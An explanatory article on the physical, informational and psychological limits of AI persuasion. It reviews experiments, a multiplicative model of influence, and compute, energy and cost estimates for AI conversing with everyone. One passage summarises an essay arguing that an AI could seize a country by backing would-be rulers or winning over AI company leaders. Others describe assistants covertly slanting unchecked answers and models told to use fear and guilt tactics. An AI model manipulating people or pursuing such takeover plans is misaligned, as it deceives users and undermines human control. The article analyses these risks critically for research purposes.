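# Physical and informational limits on how far AI can influence human attention and choices

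## What it takes to influence a population

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems influence people when they change what people look at, believe or do. Many of these systems are language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and can then write, answer questions and hold a conversation. Others are recommender systems, which choose the posts that each user sees first on video sites and social media. Whether a much more capable system could steer a whole population is an open question. The answer depends partly on limits that better software does not remove, such as the energy that computers use, the hours in a day and people's reluctance to change their minds.

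A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, and is about three quarters of an English word. Post-training is further training, after a model has learned from a large body of text, that shapes its behaviour, such as how readily it argues for a position. A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads.

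### Attention, belief and action

Attention is the limited time and mental processing that a person gives to one thing rather than another. A system can redirect it without arguing for anything. A video site that moves football clips above news clips changes what its users watch, perhaps without changing their opinions. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) includes recommender systems in its survey of AI persuasion, and its definition of persuasion does not require intent. One of its cases is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, although Google had not set out to persuade him of this.

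How much an AI changes people's opinions can also be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which language models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised both support for the petitions and the number of signatures. But across the 15 versions in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation (0.05) between the effect on opinion and the effect on signing. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

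Political scientist John Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) points to evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions when surveyed, but give those positions little weight when they vote. Measured changes in opinion are therefore a poor guide to changes in behaviour, and clicks or viewing time are a poor guide to either.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing a belief, attitude or action by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing a belief or action by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Not everyone uses the terms this way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence on belief or behaviour, treats manipulation as one harmful kind of it, and calls the narrower sense "rational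 persuasion". It also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are presented.

Harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), philosophers have mostly tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Defining it as hidden influence works well for subliminal advertising but badly for guilt trips and nagging, which the target can hardly miss. Philosophers also disagree about some truthful statements. A surgeon can truthfully tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The first makes consent more likely, and philosophers have not agreed whether deliberately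 choosing it is manipulative.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that language models changed political opinions most when they packed the conversation with factual claims and evidence. This looks like legitimate persuasion, but in the most persuasive setups, nearly three in ten of the checkable claims were inaccurate. A listener could in principle check each claim, but few people will check about twenty of them during a chat.

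Telling a model to use manipulative tactics does not always make it much more persuasive. In an experiment by Akbulut's team, one group of participants talked to a model explicitly told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt, a second talked to a model with the same goal but no such instructions, and a third read static cards. On public policy questions, the instructions raised the share of the model's replies containing a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but there was no significant difference between the two. On health questions, the explicitly manipulative model did reverse more people's preferences. Whether a persuader uses manipulation therefore matters for some limits on influence and not for others. A shortage of attention constrains honest and dishonest persuaders alike, but people's good judgement protects them only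 as long as the persuader cannot bypass it.

### Five factors that multiply

Suppose somebody wants to use an AI system to change people's minds about an issue and get them to act on it. The number who end up acting is a product:

people who act = people reached × share who attend × share of those who change their mind × share of changes that last × share of lasting changes that lead to action

Reach is the number of people offered a message or conversation. Exposure, the number who see, hear or take part in it, is much smaller. Paying attention requires some time and thought beyond exposure.

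An invented example shows how few of the people a campaign reaches may act on it. An organisation reaches 10 million people, and 2% of them give its message their attention. Of those 200,000 people, 10% change their minds, which makes 20,000. The change lasts for only 30% of them, or 6,000 people. Half of these act on their new view, which makes 3,000 people, or 0.03% of those the campaign reached.

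| Factor | Value in the example | People left | People who act if this factor alone rises tenfold, or to its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 10,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who attend | 2% | 200,000 | 30,000 |
| Share who change their mind | 10% | 20,000 | 30,000 (at its maximum) |
| Share of changes that last | 30% | 6,000 | 10,000 (at its maximum) |
| Share that lead to action | 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 (at its maximum) |

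Multiplying any factor by ten multiplies the result by ten, but some factors cannot grow that much. The share who act is already one half, so it can at most double. In a country of 60 million people, the organisation could extend its reach at most sixfold, which would raise the number of people who act to 18,000.

A low rate at any stage limits the total. If only 2% of the 10 million people attend, a persuader who permanently changes every listener's mind and gets them all to act still moves only 200,000. If everyone attends but persuasive skill stays at its original level, the result is 150,000. In this example, getting everyone's attention is worth nearly as much as perfecting every later stage. Different starting numbers could change that ranking, so the real values matter.

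Researchers were splitting influence into stages long before language models existed. Zaller based his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* on two stages, in which a person must first receive a political message and only then can accept or reject it. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a short summary of the theory, defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and comprehending it. Zaller traced the two-step idea to earlier work, including that of the social psychologist William McGuire. McGuire went on to list twelve steps, which run from exposure and attention through comprehension, yielding and remembering to behaviour and finally habit. Each step depends on all the steps before it. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* concludes that a campaign is no stronger than its weakest link. Losses also compound across the steps, even when no single step looks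 weak. If each of the twelve steps kept 80% of the people who reached it, only about 7% would complete them all.

The product can't serve as a forecasting formula, for two reasons. The first is that its factors depend on each other. In Zaller's theory, the people most engaged with politics are the most likely to receive a message, but also the best able to notice when it conflicts with their existing leanings and to resist it. If the invented campaign raised attention from 2% to 20%, the new listeners would differ from the original ones and might change their minds at a different rate. If that rate were 5% instead of 10%, 16,500 people would act instead of 30,000. If it were 15%, 43,500 would.

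The other complication is that some people act without changing their minds, like the sympathisers who signed most of the extra petitions in the 2026 experiments. For them, the middle factor in the product is the decision to act on an opinion they already held. A persuader who wants turnout or donations may therefore be able to influence more people than the share who change their minds would suggest.

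### What experiments measure

Most of the numbers in this field come from survey experiments, in which researchers recruit people, usually for pay, and randomly assign them to a message or conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a language model. The model argued for the statement with some of them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average beforehand, so the difference between their average ratings afterwards, called the point shift, measures the effect of the persuasion.

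An average shift of 10 points on a scale of 0 to 100 could mean that nobody switched sides, that everybody did, or something in between. If 50 is the dividing line and everybody moves from 30 to 40, the average rises by 10 but nobody has switched. It rises by the same amount if everybody moves from 45 to 55, and then everybody has switched. It also rises by 10 if one person in ten moves from 0 to 100 while the rest stay put, in which case 10% have switched. Many readers picture this last case, though it is probably the least realistic of the three. Akbulut and colleagues avoid the confusion by counting strengthened beliefs, such as a move from 60 to 90, separately from beliefs that cross the midpoint.

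In experiments, chatbots have changed the share of people who choose an option by both less and more than they moved average attitudes on a scale. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. The study behind that figure, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that among everyone who had talked with the chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by only about 2.1 percentage points. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot moved an index of views on benefits for undocumented immigrants by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, about 9% of the scale's range, but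 raised support for one item in the index, cheaper college tuition, by about 13 percentage points. Neither comparison is exact, because the two figures in each cover slightly different people or questions, but they show no fixed rate for converting a shift on a scale into a change in the share of people.

Zaller's account of opinion explains why the average can move when so few people convert. In *Basic processes of “attitude change”* (1992), a chapter of his book, he described people as carrying a mixture of considerations for and against a position and answering survey questions from whichever are on their mind at that moment. Persuasion adds considerations to the mixture, which makes a person somewhat more likely to answer one way in future but doesn't replace one settled opinion with another.

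Of the five factors, a survey experiment mainly measures the share of attentive people who change their minds, because the researchers pay participants for their attention. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some teams contact participants again weeks later to estimate how many changes last, and a few measure actions such as signing or donating. Field experiments test influence in conditions close to ordinary life, so their results also reflect the attention factor, and the effects they find are often far smaller. Multiplying a survey result by the size of an audience assumes that the whole audience is attentive. In the invented example, that mistake raises the estimate from 3,000 people to 150,000.

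### Four kinds of limit

AI influence will stay small only if something holds down at least one of the factors. Physical limits, meaning energy and computing power, would restrict how many messages or conversations AI systems can produce, and so how many people they can reach. Informational limits concern how much a person can take in per hour and how much a persuader can learn about people and use to steer them. Psychological limits would cap the share of listeners who change their minds and the share of those changes that last. Social limits come from habit and from other people, and include whether people choose to talk politics with a machine, whom they trust, and what rival persuaders are telling them at the same time.

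In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues named three possible constraints on AI persuasion: ever larger models need more computing power, there may be hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, and people may be unwilling to sustain demanding political conversations without being paid. They thought the last was perhaps the most important. A limit can also be real but have no effect. If the world's computers could hold only a hundred conversations a day with every person alive, no one would reach that limit, because no one has time for that many.

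## Three views of how far AI influence could go

Few researchers doubt that a chatbot can change some minds in an experiment. They disagree about what would happen if a much more capable system, or someone controlling one, tried to influence a whole country. Some expect the effect to stay small because people's attention is scarce. Others expect superpersuasion, which here means persuasive ability well beyond that of the best humans. Still others think an AI that ranks people's news and answers their questions can influence them without arguing, so persuasive ability is the wrong thing to focus on.

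Some people use "superpersuasion" more broadly, to include bribery, blackmail and even drugs. Two people can therefore disagree about whether superpersuasion is possible while making the same predictions about AI. A threat to publish someone's private messages may well change what they do, but that doesn't mean clever talk alone would.

### Attention is the bottleneck

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that AI can persuade people. He writes that five years ago he would have doubted that chatbots could be better at raising money than experienced campaigners. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether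 it is used by a swindler or by a health agency that wants people to stop smoking.

Costs give this some support. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The chatbot reduces the total by only a quarter to a half, even though generating its text costs very little. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from reaching people.

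The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, similarly says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it is unclear whether people would choose to have long, information-heavy conversations with a chatbot outside an experiment.

Another reason to expect little change is that so many people already work at persuasion. Advertisers alone spent more than $700 billion in 2021, according to Burtell and Woodside, and political campaigners and propagandists have refined their techniques for generations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by language models, takes seriously the possibility that the models will add almost nothing to these efforts.

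Simon's argument about scarce attention is strongest for persuaders who have no audience, such as a campaign that has a brilliant chatbot but must buy an audience for it. It is weaker for a company whose assistant people open every morning, and for a persuader who needs only a few listeners, such as a fraudster or an AI trying to win over the head of the company that built it. Greater skill also still matters when attention is scarce, because a campaign that persuades twice as many of its few listeners doubles its effect.

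The economist Bryan Caplan thinks there are limits to what words can make people do. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said, and Wiblin agreed. Caplan also gave a more general reason why intelligence alone achieves less than people expect. Making something usually takes several ingredients, and more of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. For example, extra workers can't build a car from half the materials. He was discussing whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning supports Simon, since better messages do little to make up for a lack of listeners.

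Caplan's example is a good argument against the view that enough intelligence would bring total control over other people, but it is a poor guide to how much milder influence AI could gain. In the example, the persuader has only ten words to get one particular man, who would be on his guard, to kill himself, which is about the most extreme thing a persuader could ask for. A political persuader might have months of conversation, want only a vote, and be free to concentrate on whoever is easiest to move. If 30 million people vote and the winner leads by one percentage point, the result reverses when just over 150,000 of the winner's voters switch to the runner-up.

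His confidence rests on intuition, and he admitted in the same interview that his intuitions about AI had been wrong. He had dismissed the technology as "vaporware" until GPT-4 got an A on his economics exam, three months after an earlier model got a D.

### Persuasive skill has no near ceiling

The argument for superpersuasion starts with talented human persuaders. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can talk strangers into a purchase, a vote or a new way of life. None of them succeeds with everybody, but perhaps most people would yield to the right persuader, whether a warm friend, a patient expert or a preacher. An AI that could speak in all of these ways, and tell which one suited each person, would persuade more people than any human ever has, even if it invented no new techniques.

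Whether the skills add up like this depends on who yields to whom. Imagine ten persuaders who each succeed with 8% of the population.

| Who yields to the ten persuaders | Share persuaded by a system that always picks the right style | Share persuaded if it picks a style at random |
|---|---|---|
| A different 8% for each persuader | 80% | 8% |
| Each persuader's successes are unrelated to the others' | 57% | 8% |
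| The same 8% for all ten | 8% | 8% |

Charismatic people show that great persuasive skill is possible, but they don't show that one system could persuade everyone whom any of them could persuade. If they all succeed with the same suggestible people, combining their styles would reach few others. Even if they succeed with different people, the system would still have to work out which style suits each person. It could try several in turn, but a listener who notices the changes in personality may leave.

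The evidence so far gives little support for matching. Simon notes that tailoring a model's answers to people's attitudes and demographics did little to make it more persuasive in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. This weakens the combined-skills argument but doesn't refute it. Someone's age and opinions may be a poor guide to what kind of person they would trust, and a model in a short experiment has far less information about its listener than a friend does.

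Good persuaders may also be scarce for a purely computational reason. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, proves that, in a mathematical model, finding a persuasive message belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case, although a listener can easily adopt the message once somebody supplies it. If real persuasion is similar, a machine that searches faster than people should find messages that they miss. But the result applies to machines too, so it gives no reason to expect that an AI could always find the best message.

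*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that it is possible to take control of a powerful country because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each did it. An AI could pick several ambitious people, help all of them, and put more effort into those who made progress. The essay answers the objection that such men were lucky by pointing out that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, and that an AI could wait for a crisis as Lenin did. An AI that won over the leaders of a large AI company would also start with a great advantage, because such companies' chat products give access to almost a billion people.

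Published plans show that these men wanted power. They don't show how much of the outcome was due to skill, because many people with similar ambitions failed, as the author concedes. Backing a portfolio of would-be rulers only partly solves this problem. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, backing a thousand of them would give a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, assuming their chances were independent. But a thousand would-be rulers of the same country would spend much of their time fighting each other, so their chances wouldn't be independent. One reader also objected that cult leaders such as Charles Manson, who used drugs and power games on his followers, didn't rely on talk alone.

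Writers who take superpersuasion seriously have made very different predictions about it. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made one of the mildest. He expected persuasion technology and defences against it to improve gradually together, leaving society somewhat, but not massively, worse at working out what is true. A version of the essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website opens with a darker prediction by Wei Dai, a computer engineer. He imagined that anyone could give a system a conclusion and an audience and get back the most convincing arguments for it, and that nobody could then join a discussion without risking their values. Chatbots now write such arguments on request, though nobody has shown that they are the most convincing ones possible. A reply printed beside Dai's prediction suggests that most people may already live in that world, and protect themselves by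 dismissing elaborate arguments and judging the people who make them.

The most detailed forecast is Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, described three systems and estimated the chance that, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, each would become possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans.

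| System | What it does to about half of the people who use it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They know it may be lying, but after talking with it they trust it more than other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have an emotional bond with it, and it affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
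| Assistant | They trust it over their friends on questions they cannot check, and let it filter most of the information they receive | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up" and thought the overall danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes.

Barnes's main reason for doubt was that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly during human evolution, so few simple tricks should still work on a wary listener. She thought modern politics fit this. Only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and the measured effects of propaganda on voting were typically one or two percentage points.

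But her evolutionary argument covers only short conversations with people whom the listener has no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but a person has time to be close to only a few others. An AI could spend hours a day with everyone. Evolution also shaped human speakers as well as listeners, and AI speakers could become more persuasive than human ones, just as cars are faster than human runners, while the listeners stay the same.

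Barnes also expected no shortage of training data. At $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a question about what the person now believed. She recognised that what people say just after a conversation may not reflect what they believe or how they will act later. A system trained on those answers might become very good at winning agreement that doesn't last.

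The best-known prediction came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general intelligence. This has happened in a narrow sense, since Jack Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 462* that AI systems have out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. But models persuade by more ordinary means than many people feared. The Decoder, a news site, contrasted Altman's warning with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models relied mainly on information, not psychological tricks. A model that beats a professional fundraiser this way still has far less influence than Barnes's persuader, which people trust above all other sources even though they know it may be lying.

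Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, draws the larger conclusion that if AI can out-persuade people, those who control AI can change society. That skips several steps. Persuading a paid volunteer doesn't give anyone an audience, though some of the companies that control AI already have one.

### Control of the channel matters more than argument

Burtell and Woodside imagine a user asking a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner. The companion names a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned. It gives no argument for the restaurant, and the user may never think about the choice again. In their next example, the user has just watched a political debate. The companion asks what the user thought of it, then steers the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates.

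Barnes's imaginary assistant shows how this kind of influence could build up without ever having to overcome resistance. The assistant answers everyday questions well, and because the user can check those answers, the user comes to trust it on questions that are harder to check. Eventually the user reads the assistant's summary of the news instead of the news itself, and is reluctant to switch to another product. By then, whoever controls the assistant decides much of what the user hears about.

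Of the five factors that multiply, attention is rarely a constraint for such an assistant, because people who ask a question usually read the answer. The assistant also doesn't always have to change a belief. Suppose, hypothetically, that an assistant answers 50 million shopping questions a day, and that recommending a different brand changes what 2% of the people asking buy. It would redirect a million purchases a day, mostly by people who had no strong preference.

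Most people who worry about this are thinking of the owners of AI systems. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* warns that people may come to defer to models that they treat as assistants, colleagues or partners. This would be especially harmful if advertising paid for the models and companies sold control over the models' biases to the highest bidder. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans for advertisements in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #152*. A company can sell advertisements without selling influence over its model's answers, but its advertisers would like to buy that influence.

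Governments and other powerful groups may also want to influence what AI does. In October 2026, the economist Robin Hanson commented on the idea of using AI to judge court cases. He wrote that whenever an AI takes charge of something important, people have to wonder how its maker will respond to powerful parties who want it slanted in their favor (quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #191*).

The pressure could also come earlier, on the material models learn from. In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford welcomes the finding that models persuade best with facts and evidence. But he describes a pessimistic possibility in which rival political groups compete to get their own facts into the models, and try to take over the institutions that produce facts if they can't find or invent enough. He doubts that this would make facts worthless, because they can be partly corrupted without being completely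 corrupted.

Burtell and Woodside suggest that what works for restaurants would also work for political beliefs. This is the weakest step in their argument. People may care much more about who governs them than about where they eat, and a supporter of the criticised candidate may notice what the companion is doing, so success in influencing small choices is weak evidence about large ones.

Users' trust helps an assistant's owner but also limits them. If users catch the assistant giving slanted answers, they may stop believing it or move to a rival, so it is safest for the owner to slant answers that users can't or don't check, which include many answers about politics. The owner has much more freedom if switching wouldn't help because every assistant has the same bias, or if switching is hard because one assistant holds years of a person's records that can't easily be moved.

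Newspaper owners and search engines have long had a form of this power, since they decide what people see. An assistant could extend it to far more of a person's day, including shopping, work, health and private worries, without being especially intelligent. Evidence that people routinely ignore or double-check their assistants would therefore reassure somebody like Hanson much more than evidence that chatbots argue badly.

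### Where the views part

These positions are easier to combine than they first appear. Simon may be right about a campaign that has to find an audience, and Barnes about an assistant that already has one. A persuader of no more than human skill could also have enormous influence if it spent an hour a day with everyone. To choose between the views, or work out how much of each is right, one has to answer more specific questions:

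1. Would energy or computing power run out before AI systems could talk to everybody? Superpersuasion on a national scale requires that they would not.
2. How much can a person take in? If the answer is very little, producing more messages soon stops helping.
3. What does mathematical theory allow a persuader to achieve, especially when listeners know what it wants?
4. Is a population harder to steer than the same number of separate individuals? The argument from dictators assumes that skill can overcome the chaos of politics.
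5. How persuasive can a conversation with AI become, and are there signs of a ceiling? The combined-skills argument depends on this most directly.
6. Do the changes last, and do people act on them?
7. Will people listen to a persuasive AI when nobody pays them to? Simon's case rests largely on their reluctance.
8. How far can feeds, assistants and companions steer people who already use them? This is where the restaurant and the election may turn out to differ.
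9. Do resistance and rival persuaders cancel the effect? Kokotajlo expected better defences to absorb much of it, while the LessWrong essay's author expects societies to fail against a superhuman opponent.

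## Would energy or computing power run out first?

Neither energy nor computing power would run out if an AI had one conversation with every person alive. It would write about as many tokens as Google now handles in a few hours, and use about as much electricity as one large data centre does in half a day. Much heavier use could reach a limit, such as filling everyone's waking hours with AI text. That would use a large part of the world's AI chips and cost about $10 billion a day, so chips and money would probably run short before electricity.

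### One conversation with everyone

Suppose an AI talks once with each of the world's 8.2 billion people and writes six replies of 294 words, a length taken from a persuasion experiment. That makes 1,764 words, or about 2,350 tokens, per person and about 19 trillion tokens in all. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 4.4 trillion an hour. At that rate, the conversations would take about four and a half hours.

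This leaves out reading. A language model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If its standing instructions are 500 tokens long and the person types 50 tokens at a time, the model reads 550 tokens before its first reply and 2,760 before its sixth. Over the conversation it reads about 9,900 tokens, four times as many as it writes. Reading and writing together come to 100 trillion tokens for the whole world, or 23 hours of Google's volume. Operators avoid much of this work by storing intermediate results from text the model has already read.

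*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, including tokens the models read. At that rate, they would use as many tokens in seven weeks as an AI would need for one conversation with each person on Earth.

Google's total is an imperfect measure because it mixes small and large models, and many of its tokens probably go to short search summaries. An hour of Google's volume might therefore provide much less than an hour of good conversation. Estimating what the world's chips could do if they all ran one large model avoids this problem.

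Epoch AI estimated this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that was the strongest anyone could download at the time. It has a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The calculation covered 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch worked out how long the chips would spend on arithmetic and on moving data from memory, then corrected the result using 111 test runs.

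If each request involved reading 8,000 tokens and writing 1,000, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second and finish the AI's side of a conversation with everyone in 16 minutes. If the model first read a 25,000-token file on each person, the rate would fall to 6 billion tokens a second and the job would take 54 minutes. With a file of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, it would take nearly 11 hours, about forty times as long as without a file.

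The best closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, so they would be slower. But even a tenfold slowdown would stretch the 16 minutes to less than three hours.

### Text in every waking hour

A person reading 240 words a minute for 16 hours could read about 307,000 tokens a day. The whole world reading at that rate would need 2.5 quadrillion tokens a day, 24 times Google's daily volume in May 2026. Google's volume includes the tokens its models process as input as well as those they generate. Epoch assumes that they generate one token for every eight they process as input, or about 130 million a second. The world's readers would need 29 billion a second, about 220 times as many.

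The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have supplied about two thirds of the computing power needed, if each request stayed short. The world's other AI chips might have supplied the rest, but they would have had no capacity left for other work.

This is close to the most computing an AI could usefully use to write text for people, since nobody could read more. A more plausible companion that takes up an hour of each person's day would need 1.8 billion tokens a second, or 9% of what the Blackwell chips could generate.

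### Electricity

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports how much energy Google's machines used to answer prompts in the Gemini app. The median text prompt took 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, and ordinary processors and memory used 0.06 Wh. The remaining 0.04 Wh went to overheads such as cooling and to idle machines kept ready for busy periods. The figure excludes the energy used by model training, the outside network and the user's device.

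Six prompts at this rate take 1.4 Wh per person, or 12 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. At full power, the site would use 12 GWh in about 11 hours. Colossus 2, the next largest at 946 megawatts, would take an hour longer. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates for individual sites to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

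A median is a poor guide to long or difficult conversations. Google's researchers ranked its models by their average energy per prompt and took the model that handled the middle prompt, so a minority of very demanding prompts barely affects the result. Other estimates are higher:

- Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. One conversation with everyone would then take 30 GWh.
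- IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 Microsoft Research study that estimated 0.31 Wh for a typical query but 3.91 Wh for a long answer from a model that reasons at length first. At the higher figure, the conversations would take 192 GWh, or nearly eight days of New Carlisle's full power.

A separate calculation supports the lower end of this range. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025. Even if the Blackwell chips had used all of it to write their 20 billion tokens a second, each token would have taken 1.5 joules. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would need 8 GWh.

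Filling every waking hour is much more demanding. If every 294 words take 0.24 Wh, each person's daily reading takes 188 Wh, about what a television uses in two hours. For everyone, this averages 64 GW, which is more than twice the AI capacity of late 2025 and, by Ostrovsky's figures, about half of what American industry used on average that year. The world could generate that much extra electricity if somebody paid for it. But if the model reasoned at length before every reply, the total would exceed 1,000 GW, and electricity would be a serious obstacle.

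Better software could change these figures quickly. Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of improvements to the models. A fall that large is unlikely to happen every year.

### Money, voice and video

In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million tokens written, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. At Kimi's price, the AI's side of one conversation costs just under a cent, so doing this for everyone in the world would cost $77 million. Charging the same rate for everything the model reads, which overstates the cost, raises the total to about $400 million. On that basis, GPT-5.5 would cost $3 billion, or 37 cents a person. By comparison, Google expects to spend about $190 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026.

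The table uses the cheaper model and counts only the tokens it writes. The energy column assumes 0.24 Wh per reply.

| Text for all 8.2 billion people | Tokens written | Compared with Google's volume in May 2026 | Energy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation each | 19 trillion, once | 4.4 hours of it | 12 GWh | $77 million |
| An hour of reading a day | 157 trillion a day | 1.5 times as much | 4 GW | $630 million a day |
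| Reading in every waking hour | 2.5 quadrillion a day | 24 times as much | 64 GW | $10 billion a day |

The last row comes to $3.7 trillion a year, which no company or government could easily pay. But that is only $1.23 a day per person, and most persuaders need to reach far fewer people. In a country of 60 million, an hour of text a day for everyone would cost about $140 million a month. One conversation with each person would cost at most $3 million, even though this figure overestimates the cost of reading.

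The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. At the slowest of these rates, the $10 billion a day would fall to about $1 billion a day within a year.

Voice costs more than text because the model has to produce sound as well as choose words. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, the six replies last about 12 minutes. If the model used 30 tokens for each second of speech, a round number chosen for illustration, it would produce nine times as many tokens as for text. At Kimi's text price, speaking the replies to everyone in the world would cost about $700 million. Producing that much audio is feasible. It would be three times the 60,000 years of audio that Pichai reported Google had marked with its invisible watermark for AI-made content, which is almost four minutes for each person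 alive.

Money could become a limit if video were made separately for each person. At an assumed 10 cents per second, 12 minutes would cost $71 a person and about $580 billion for the world, not far below what advertisers worldwide spent in 2021. An animated face might cost far less than scenes generated from scratch. A persuader could also make one film and show it to a billion people, but the film couldn't answer each viewer.

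### How far chips are from the physical minimum

Physics does set a minimum energy for ordinary computing. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least this much heat:

energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. In a warm room, at 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

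Epoch's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about a trillion simple operations for each token written, including a share of the operations used to read the input. The number of bits each operation erases depends on the chip's design. If it is ten, the minimum energy is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules per token. The 1.5 joules calculated above is 50 million times as much. In that calculation, the power of every AI data centre was attributed to the Blackwell chips, so the true gap may be several times smaller, but it would still be a factor of millions.

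At Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing information, one conversation with each person on Earth would use about as much electricity as a television does in two hours. Supplying text to everyone in every waking hour would take about 900 watts, less than many kettles use. Nobody knows how to build such a computer. Epoch reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by roughly 40% a year, and at that pace closing the 50-million-fold gap between today's chips and the limit would take more than fifty years. Practical obstacles would probably stop the improvement long before then. But Landauer's limit gives no reason to expect AI influence to stay small. It doesn't apply to computers that avoid erasing information, which are possible in principle.

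### What could still make computing scarce

The supply of computing is growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) estimates how many demanding requests all the AI chips sold so far could serve at once. That number grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, the difference arises because the estimate assumes 262,000 tokens of stored context per request. Memory therefore matters as much as arithmetic, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are especially good at such work. In a test on one real model, the newest of these chips reached only about half the predicted speed.

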